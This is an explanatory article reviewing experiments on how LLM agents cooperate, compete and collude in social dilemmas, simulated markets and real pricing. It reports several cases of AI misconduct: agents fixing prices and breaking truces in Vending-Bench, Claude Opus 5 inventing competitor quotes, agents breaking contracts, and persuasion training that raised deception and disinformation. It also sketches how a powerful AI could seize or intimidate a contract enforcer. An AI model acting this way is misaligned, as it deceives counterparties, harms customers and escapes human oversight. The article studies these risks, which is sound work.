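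With no memory, most models cooperated very little in two of the games. Two rounds of memory often raised cooperation sharply. In the public goods game, Llama 3.3 70B went from 3% to almost 100%. Beyond the first few rounds, however, more memory tended to reduce cooperation, which declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92% with two rounds of memory to 21% with 80. A larger version, GPT-OSS-120B, cooperated fully in that game however much it remembered, but fell from 75% to 4% in the public goods game.

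Liu and colleagues tested whether long records reduced cooperation because of their length or their content. They kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the content had caused the drop. Agents with long memories still see old offences, which can prolong cycles of retaliation. When an agent that remembered 80 rounds played one that remembered two, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less.

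Asking the agents for a decision without written reasoning often reduced the damage. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. But Liu and colleagues picked the game with the largest effect for each model, so this difference is not typical.

Training could also undo the harm. Mistral-7B, a small model, cooperated about half the time in the public goods game when it could see 80 rounds. After training on examples of reasoning about the long-term future, it cooperated almost always, and it improved greatly in three games the examples did not cover. Nearly all the examples ended in cooperation, so it may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. A model that cooperates whatever happens works well with its own copies, but others can easily exploit it.

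### Cooperation out of habit

High cooperation can also be a sign that a model isn't responding to the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game designed to study how groups decide about limiting climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a probability the players know.

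If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 36 on average when the risk of disaster is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and by just reaching the target when it is higher. In the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target at 90% risk and none did at 10%.

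Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the affordable kind that a company might deploy in large numbers. Playing with their own copies, four of them contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, when the money protected nobody and was simply lost:

| Units contributed at zero risk | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, "only your own cash matters" |
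|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

(The last column's heading paraphrases a longer instruction.) Generosity can't explain these payments, because no other player gained from them. Ignorance doesn't fully explain them either. In separate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly identify which strategy paid better at a given risk above zero, but they then contributed about the same amount. The models seem to have treated paying an equal share as normal. This also weakens the interpretation of Claude's last-round cooperation as concern for the partner, although Haiku is a much smaller model than Opus.

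The models responded to their partners, but not very well. When a model played with five programs that always contributed the maximum, the pool would reach its target without the model's help, so its best move was to contribute nothing. No model did this, although GPT-5.6 Luna came close with 4.5 units. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the pool was full or could no longer be filled.

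A fixed strategy that works among copies of one model can fail when a different model joins the group. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time by each contributing exactly 2 units a round. Qwen3-235B also usually contributed 2, but it tended to contribute nothing in the last round. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than their share, so they could make up the shortfall.

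Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate selection, with agents copying whichever model earned more. In a population of six, all playing in one group, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least in a group always ends up with more than the others. At 90% risk, groups formed by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. This fits the evolutionary models, in which how well cooperators do depends on whom they interact with.

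People adjusted more to their partners than language models did in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026). In data from an earlier experiment, people cooperated 56% of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner, but only 28.5% when their partners kept changing and they couldn't build trust. Of five small models with freely available weights, Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated in both conditions, two others cooperated more than 87% of the time in both, and the remaining two cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. The study is small and has no statistical tests. Its prompt also told each model to act as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, so the results are weak evidence about how these models would act without that instruction.

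### Scarce resources

Agents can also fail collectively, even if none of them is selfish, when too many want the same thing at once. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as charging points for electric cars. If demand is within capacity, agents that use the resource gain a point and those that hold back lose one. If demand exceeds capacity, the scores are reversed.

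Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, each agent tossed a weighted coin. The more sophisticated ones added different language models, learning from results, and a tendency to form groups with similar agents. The most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about half of the agents, but the coin-tossers did best when it could serve fewer.

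This is because independent coin tosses tend to cancel out, whereas agents that learn from the same history tend to make the same choice. If all seven do so, demand swings between zero and seven. The swings are smaller when the agents split into two groups of three that make opposite choices, with one agent acting alone. This is why forming groups helped when the resource was scarce.

The word "intelligence" in the title is misleading. The agents ran on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with 124 to 410 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models that Takemoto tested, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Each model predicted the next number in a list of past demand, and outside code turned the prediction into a decision, so the models didn't reason about charging points. The comparison was also uneven, because Johnson weighted the coins so that average demand would exactly match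 capacity. The experiment shows that diversity and learning can make crowding worse, but it does not compare more intelligent agents with less intelligent ones. Johnson mentions a separate test by Mori and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game. That test would be more relevant, but Johnson's single sentence about it provides little evidence.

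### Why the results conflict

How much a model cooperates evidently depends a great deal on the test. Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in three of these studies, cooperated 20% of the time in Affonso's games, contributed 94% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, and cooperated 100% of the time in Liu and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma once it could remember at least one round.

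| Study | Goal given to the agents | Partners | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | None in the sample prompt | Programs, and other models for 16 of the 25 | Mostly 10 |
| Yadav and colleagues | The group's revenue | Copies | 20 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Copies | 15 |
| Liu and colleagues | Long-term rewards | Copies | Up to 500 |
| Huynh and colleagues | None, or own cash | Copies, programs and other models | 10 |
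| Gao and Raffo | Own points, playing as a human | Another agent, with or without memory | 100 |

Instructions make a large difference. In the zero-risk results, adding one passage about cash took Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18 units to almost none. A model with no stated goal has to infer the intended one, and two models with the same values could infer different goals. Companies give their agents goals, so experiments that leave the goal out may poorly predict how the same models would behave when deployed.

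Payoffs also affect how cooperation scores should be interpreted. Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma all pay each player 3 points for mutual cooperation, but the reward for defecting against a cooperator ranges from 4 to 7. When it is 7, two cooperators earn 6 points in total, while a defector and a cooperator earn 7. Even a player who valued the partner's points as much as its own would then prefer to defect against a cooperator in a single round. A low score in that version therefore may not indicate selfishness, and an average over several versions combines games in which such a player would make different moves.

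The number of rounds matters because in a single round there is no future cooperation to protect. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested cooperated far less without memory, and the models in CoopEval, another 2026 set of tests, defected in one-shot dilemmas. Partners also matter, because a model that returns favours will look very cooperative with its own copies and much less so among defectors, though its strategy is the same.

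These experiments show no consistent effect of capability on cooperation. Comparisons between models don't separate the effect of capability from that of the developer's training. The few comparisons that change only one thing, such as the amount of reasoning or memory, have different results in different games.

The models tested are also ageing. GPT-4o, the o1 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 models were already at least a generation behind by the time of Affonso's study in April 2026, and developers have since replaced the strongest models in that study. Cooperation changed so much between generations of OpenAI's and Google's models that these figures can't be applied to the systems of late 2026. The newest models in any of the experiments are GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Huynh and colleagues chose as models for everyday use. Luna was the only one of their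 five models that contributed nothing at zero risk under the original prompt, and the only one that, once it had a clear goal, raised its contribution from a small amount at low risk to a full share at high risk. It adapted to the stakes better than the others, and it used that ability to contribute less when its partners were generous.

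## Experiments on competition among AI agents, with and without enforceable agreements

In most of those games, every agent kept its model and instructions however badly it did. In a market, people would replace an assistant that kept losing money. Several research teams have included this kind of selection in their experiments by letting successful agents spread and unsuccessful ones disappear.

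### Copying whatever pays

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who relied on AI assistants in social dilemmas. Each user had one of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either collective-minded or selfish. The model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program that chose the moves. The researchers collected 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game. Because programs run almost instantly, the groups could be much larger than in experiments that query a language model every round.

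The three games last 20 rounds, and in each round a player either cooperates or defects. One is a public goods game. Another resembles the climate game, except that everyone benefits in any round when at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a shared resource such as a forest, which recovers if they hold back but is permanently lost if they all take as much as they can in the same round. Players see how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and they can't communicate.

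In each generation, every user plays four games in random groups. Each user then compares payoffs with one other user, picked at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chance of copying is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the other user's payoff minus one's own. A user copies someone with an equal payoff 50% of the time, someone who earned 0.2 more 55% of the time, and someone who earned 0.2 less 45% of the time. The pressure to copy higher earners is mild, but it continues for 2,000 generations. The table shows where the population ended up. Welfare runs from 0%, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

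| Game | Collective-minded users, groups of 4 | Collective-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in the public goods and shared resource games. The 91% in the shared resource game is partly due to Gemini, which 84% of users had by the end. Its programs conserved the resource well in small groups even when the instruction was to be selfish.

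Group size matters partly because it changes how much a player loses by cooperating. The public goods game again doubles contributions, so giving 1 unit returns half a unit to the giver in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups also help because some of them happen to contain only cooperators. If half of all users are collective-minded, a user's three partners in a group of four will all be collective-minded one time in eight, but the chance that 63 partners all are is practically zero. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because groups form at random, so selfish and collective-minded users meet the same partners on average. The results also barely changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out luck. A collective-minded user can therefore do better than a selfish one only if its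 cooperation changes what its partners do. In a group of four it often does, because many programs keep cooperating only while enough others do, and a single defector may be enough to make them stop. Among 64 players, hardly any program would react to one defector.

The selfishness in this experiment comes from users' instructions, so the results provide little evidence about how the models would behave without them. The simulated users also care only about payoffs, whereas real users might stay with a brand they like or refuse to give an instruction they find distasteful.

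Selection can favour cooperation without outside help if players can tell who defected. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote strategies for prisoner's dilemmas in which the same two players meet 1,000 times. Populations of 12 started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents. Aggressive agents took over in only 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When two thirds of the agents started out aggressive and random errors reversed 10% of moves, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance, so selection no longer favoured cooperation much.

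Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues' results but does not resolve it. The number of players could explain much of the conflict. A player who retaliates in a two-player game hurts only the defector, while one who stops cooperating in a group of 64 anonymous players also hurts the other cooperators.

### Four ways to support cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents better ways to hold each other to a deal. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with extended reasoning and one without. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each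 name a price, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points.

When the agents played a game only once, the newer models almost always defected, with or without extended reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms, one at a time.

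With *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. With *reputation*, each player gets a new partner every round and can see what that partner did recently. In a fuller version, players can also see how their partner's earlier partners behaved.

With *mediation*, players can let a third party move for them. The mediator announces its plan in advance, for example to cooperate if both players delegate to it and to defect if only one does. As with programs that read each other, a player who refuses to take part faces defection, so refusing gains them nothing.

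With *contracts*, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 for also defecting. A selfish player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does. The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on the proposals, so one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

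The next table gives average payoffs across the four games, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
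| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, but in practice changing partners made cooperation much harder. In a repeated game, the partner who was cheated can punish the cheat in later rounds. If partners change every round, strangers have to punish the cheat instead, and a stranger who does so gets a defection on its own record, which its next partner may not be able to tell from greed. The fuller version of reputation provides some of the missing information, but it didn't help, perhaps because the models couldn't make good use of so much history.

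The models also gave their partners little reason to build a good record, because they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. About 58% of their written reasoning under this mechanism mentioned uncertainty about what others would do. In a test on the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated somewhat more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what reputation should encourage.

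Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by letting each model's share of the population grow when it scored above average and shrink when it scored below, for 1,000 steps. They report that cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts. Some models handled a mechanism badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Such models lost points and became rarer, so agents that cooperated reliably met more partners like themselves.

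This does not prove that the mechanisms withstand every kind of competition. Selection could only change how common the six models were, so no new model could appear that had, for instance, learned to write misleading contracts. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so a population that starts with enough defectors might never escape it.

### The same pressure with opposite results

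In both studies, agents that earn more become more common. This pressure ruined cooperation in large groups in Willis and colleagues' study, where players were anonymous and couldn't make deals. But it made cooperation almost universal in Tewolde and colleagues' study, where players could make deals that the software enforced.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two studies also used different models, games and instructions. CoopEval allows a cleaner comparison because it kept the models, games and selection rule the same across conditions. Selection left payoffs near zero without a mechanism and near the maximum with contracts. But its games had only two or three players, and Willis and colleagues found far less damage in small groups. CoopEval's results therefore don't show whether 64 agents would agree on a contract and notice who broke it.

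Contracts achieve much less without enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate catering contracts between a customer and a supplier, then carry them out over several simulated weeks. Without enforcement, the agents broke contracts with partners who kept to them in 16% to 90% of episodes, and about as often when the contracts became easier to keep. Telling the agents not to break contracts, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

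So an instruction can replace some enforcement, as good values presumably could. But the agents that kept their promises earned considerably less. If users copied whichever instructions earned the most, as they did in Willis and colleagues' simulation, instructions to be honest might gradually disappear.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested contracts that software enforces. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the matching colour. One agent starts with plenty of red chips and the other with plenty of blue ones, so on many boards at least one needs the other's help. Under ordinary promises, an agent can accept a chip and then refuse to give one in return. Under one kind of contract, the game transfers the promised chip automatically, and an agent that has run out of chips scores zero.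 Contracts of this type could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. Wyse and colleagues consider plain promises especially unreliable between AI agents, which may have no lasting reputation to protect.

### Who would enforce the deals

In these experiments, the researchers' software enforces agreements, and the players cannot bribe it, switch it off or escape it. Agents in the real world would need a similar enforcer, and what could serve as one depends on how powerful the agents are.

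People can do most of the work of enforcing agreements between today's agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends named arbitrators, cancellation periods, and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically. It warns that arbitration and cancellation work only at human speed. An agent that makes thousands of deals an hour could do a lot of damage before anyone reviewed a complaint.

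In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a faster check. Before an agent can carry out an operation, such as a purchase, it must supply a mathematical proof that the operation respects the agreed limits, and a computer checks the proof. The other party doesn't have to trust the agent or look inside it. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold even if the agent tries to break them. But the guarantee covers only operations that pass through the system, so somebody has to run the system and keep agents from going around it. Whether the guarantee makes anyone safe also depends on how well the system's model matches the world.

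That last requirement is the difficult one when the parties are very powerful AI systems. A fine of 3 points deters only a player that can't take the points back. An AI system that could seize the computers on which a contract runs, or intimidate the people who maintain them, would have little reason to fear the fine. An enforcer therefore has to be stronger than the party it restrains, or able to call on others who together are stronger. Human governments might be able to enforce agreements for a while. Later, enforcement might require a coalition of AI systems, which would first have to solve the commitment problem among themselves.

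Unlike the other mechanisms, repeated play needs no enforcer, and after selection it worked about as well as contracts. But it protects only players who can still retaliate, and humans might not be able to retaliate against much stronger AI systems.

An enforcer that AI systems chose for themselves also wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else. CoopEval's games have no bystanders, so whatever benefits the players counts as success, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their work could help agents collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) instead proposes public rules for market agents, with a permanent record of every enforcement action. The rules are meant to restrain even agents that would otherwise collude. They can protect customers because someone other than the sellers makes them. If very capable AI systems wrote and enforced all the rules, humans would be like customers with no regulator.

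### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Competition may harm people who aren't competing. In *Moloch's Bargain* (named after Alexander's essay), El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience and then measured how often they misled it. They wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

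For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. An audience of 20 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different life story, commented on each version and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for deception and other harms.

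The study's headline figures are a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement accompanied by 188.6% more disinformation. One social media post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78. One sales pitch described a watch case as having a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description didn't mention.

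The sales result is much weaker than it sounds. "Sales" here means how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's. They did so 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The 14.0% rise in deceptive pitches came from the other training method, while the method that gained 6.3 points raised them by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise was also small in absolute terms, from about 23 deceptive pitches to 27 among 1,024 products. Three repeated checks of the untrained model found between 18 and 26, so the difference could easily be noise.

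The disinformation result is stronger because both halves of it came from the same model and method. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But when El and Zou trained Llama for the same task, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while engagement rose. Across all the tasks, average harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, though those posts also encouraged unsafe behaviour more often after training.

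The main limitation is the simulated audience. It sees two messages and can't look anything up, so an invented detail can win approval without any risk of losing a sale when it's found to be false. Real customers can return a watch case falsely advertised as silicone, and El and Zou accept that real audiences might punish such inventions. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, populist rhetoric and deceptive selling still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't.

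The simulation did predict one human reaction well. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the false claims were the reason.

The experiment is also a fairly weak test of Alexander's trap, because each model competed against another version of its own text and faced no pressure from a rival firm. El and Zou found that rewarding approval can sometimes produce dishonesty as a side effect, which would be a problem even for a company with no competitors. Competition would make it harder for a company to stop rewarding approval. An outside rule could help, as in the games. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but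 they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

### Selection that the agents know nothing about

Agents in a competition may behave badly because they understand which behavior is rewarded. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) ruled this out in an experiment where the agents had no memory, received no feedback, and didn't know that they were in a market. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds, each involving two multiplications of five-digit numbers. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions.

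Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer carried a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. An agent that used 309 tokens per problem, the average at the start, lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, which received a rewritten version of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable agents.

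| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per problem, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to do this kind of arithmetic, and agents that did so went bankrupt. Surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs of this market, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

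The last row shows a version without selection, in which the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this increase wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude tends to make instructions more careful when it rewrites them. The rewriting may therefore have caused some of the rise to 94%, but it can't have caused the fall to 10%, since it seems to raise accuracy.

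This experiment supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because selection made a population worse at its job without any agent wanting, planning or knowing anything. It also supports Boudry and Friederich's reply that the outcome depends on what the selectors reward, because the same procedure produced excellent agents when the market penalized mistakes. The useless agents prospered only because customers paid for answers without checking them. Customers are unlikely to keep doing that for arithmetic, but they might for legal or medical advice, where they may not find out for years that an answer was wrong. The experiment used only one model and one kind of task. The link between writing more and being right was already well known, but other links between traits may be harder to foresee.

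An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested whether cooperation would survive selection. Twelve copies of a model played a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, which receives twice the amount given. No two agents met twice, but each donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and a little about the recipient's earlier partners. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

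Cooperation grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably grow with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined with GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so this ranking no longer matters much, but results also varied between runs of the same model. Claude's cooperation grew in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. A small difference in initial generosity may therefore determine whether cooperation grows, though five runs are too few to be sure.

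Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Claude's agents used this option in only 0.06% of encounters, but they ended up with more resources on average when it was available. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up with much less when it was available.

Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version without selection, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, so it is hard to say how much of Claude's improvement was due to competition. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If this difference drove the results, cooperation among the Claude agents would have grown even if the survivors had been picked at random, and the improvement would be due to Claude's training.

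## What deployed AI systems have done

Companies already let software set prices, gather data and do office work. Researchers don't choose the players, prizes and rules in these settings, as they do in experiments. Nearly all of this software acts for a human owner, so any greed or restraint in its behavior may come from the owner.

### Petrol prices in Germany

The German petrol stations that Hammond and colleagues cite as an example of collusion are also the best-measured case of automated systems coordinating. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how profit margins changed after pricing software that learns from experience became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records for the whole country because, since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel.

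The records did not show which stations used the software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how stations behaved. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists, explain the method in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to shifts in the oil price and the local weather. If at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

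Stations that adopted the software might have earned more anyway, for example because they had better managers. To allow for this, the economists predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had. A head office's decision to support the software should have little to do with the manager of any one station.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no local rival gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Hammond and colleagues' figure of 28% comes from an early draft. In Assad and colleagues' 2021 version, margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%. Prices in those markets rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

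The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Better demand forecasting alone should also have helped stations with no rival, or with a rival that hadn't adopted the software. The economists also found a likely mechanism. Where both stations had adopted, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its price rises.

A station gains little from cutting its price if its rival matches the cut quickly. In an invented example, two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 11.6 cents a litre, earning €58 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent, takes 200 litres an hour from the other, and now earns €74 an hour. If the other takes six hours to match the cut, the first station gains about €97. If software matches it within five minutes, the first station gains only €1.35. Both then earn €53 an hour, so the first station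 loses that gain in about a quarter of an hour and has no reason to undercut.

This is the same kind of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The stations cooperated successfully, and motorists, who had no part in the arrangement, paid higher prices. Public price data may have helped the stations cooperate, because rivals' software could use it to spot every price cut. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the software gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

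The economists inferred both adoption and collusion from prices. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations bought the same program. If they did, one supplier's software may have been coordinating their prices. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. They add that using such software is probably legal under competition law in most countries, because the laws target communication between competitors and these programs don't need any. The software also didn't need human-level intelligence or any concern for others. The case therefore gives some support to the cooperation claim and none to the inclusion claim.

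### Language models as sellers

Language models might not need a year to learn to collude on prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that older pricing algorithms often needed long training and could be exploited by competitors, whereas language models can work in many settings from ordinary written instructions. Their training data presumably also includes a good deal about cartels.

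In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models traded in simulated auctions and could talk to each other. Without any prompt suggesting it, they agreed on minimum prices, enforced them, and took turns at the profitable trades. The share of games that scored at least 7 for illegality was 75% for xAI's Grok 4, 51% for OpenAI's o3, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 32% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. o3 seems to have cooperated more readily with supposed rivals in these auctions than with its coworkers in Yadav and colleagues' imaginary company, where it withheld information despite instructions to cooperate.

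The start-up Andon Labs runs a longer test, Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and is scored on how much money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

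The models soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined several such schemes and broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors when it bargained with suppliers. It also recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Like the ethics professors who condemned eating meat but still ate it, Opus 5 clearly knew a rule and wasn't sufficiently moved by it.

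The broken truces are evidence against expecting capable AI systems to keep their promises to each other. They also helped the simulated customers, since a cartel that keeps collapsing can't hold prices up for long. The German software seems to have avoided such collapses by matching price cuts at once. Real sellers would also use a variety of models, while *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that most studies of AI collusion assume identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Results from copies of one model may therefore overstate the danger of collusion.

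Successive Claude models have not behaved steadily better or worse in Andon Labs' tests. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena and earned just over $8,000 on average when it ran the business alone, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels and showed none of its predecessors' deception, but also earned less. The bad behaviour returned in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, where Claude Fable 5, competing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, was the only model to initiate price collusion. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. Opus 5, which broke the 11 truces, earned about $11,200 on average when it worked alone.

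The test rewards only money, so an honest model that gives refunds will score lower than an equally able model that refuses them. The agents may also have suspected that the customers were imaginary. The results therefore don't prove that better business skills bring worse ethics. They are more useful as a warning to companies that give an agent a profit target and no other measure of success.

### Crawlers and a shared server

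Automated systems can also damage shared resources. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their pages. In March 2025, Drew DeVault of SourceHut, a small company that hosts programmers' code, described the effects in a blog post, *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025). For months, fending off crawlers had taken 20% to 100% of DeVault's working time each week. SourceHut was having dozens of brief outages a week, important projects were weeks or months late, and its defences sometimes hurt real users mistaken for bots.

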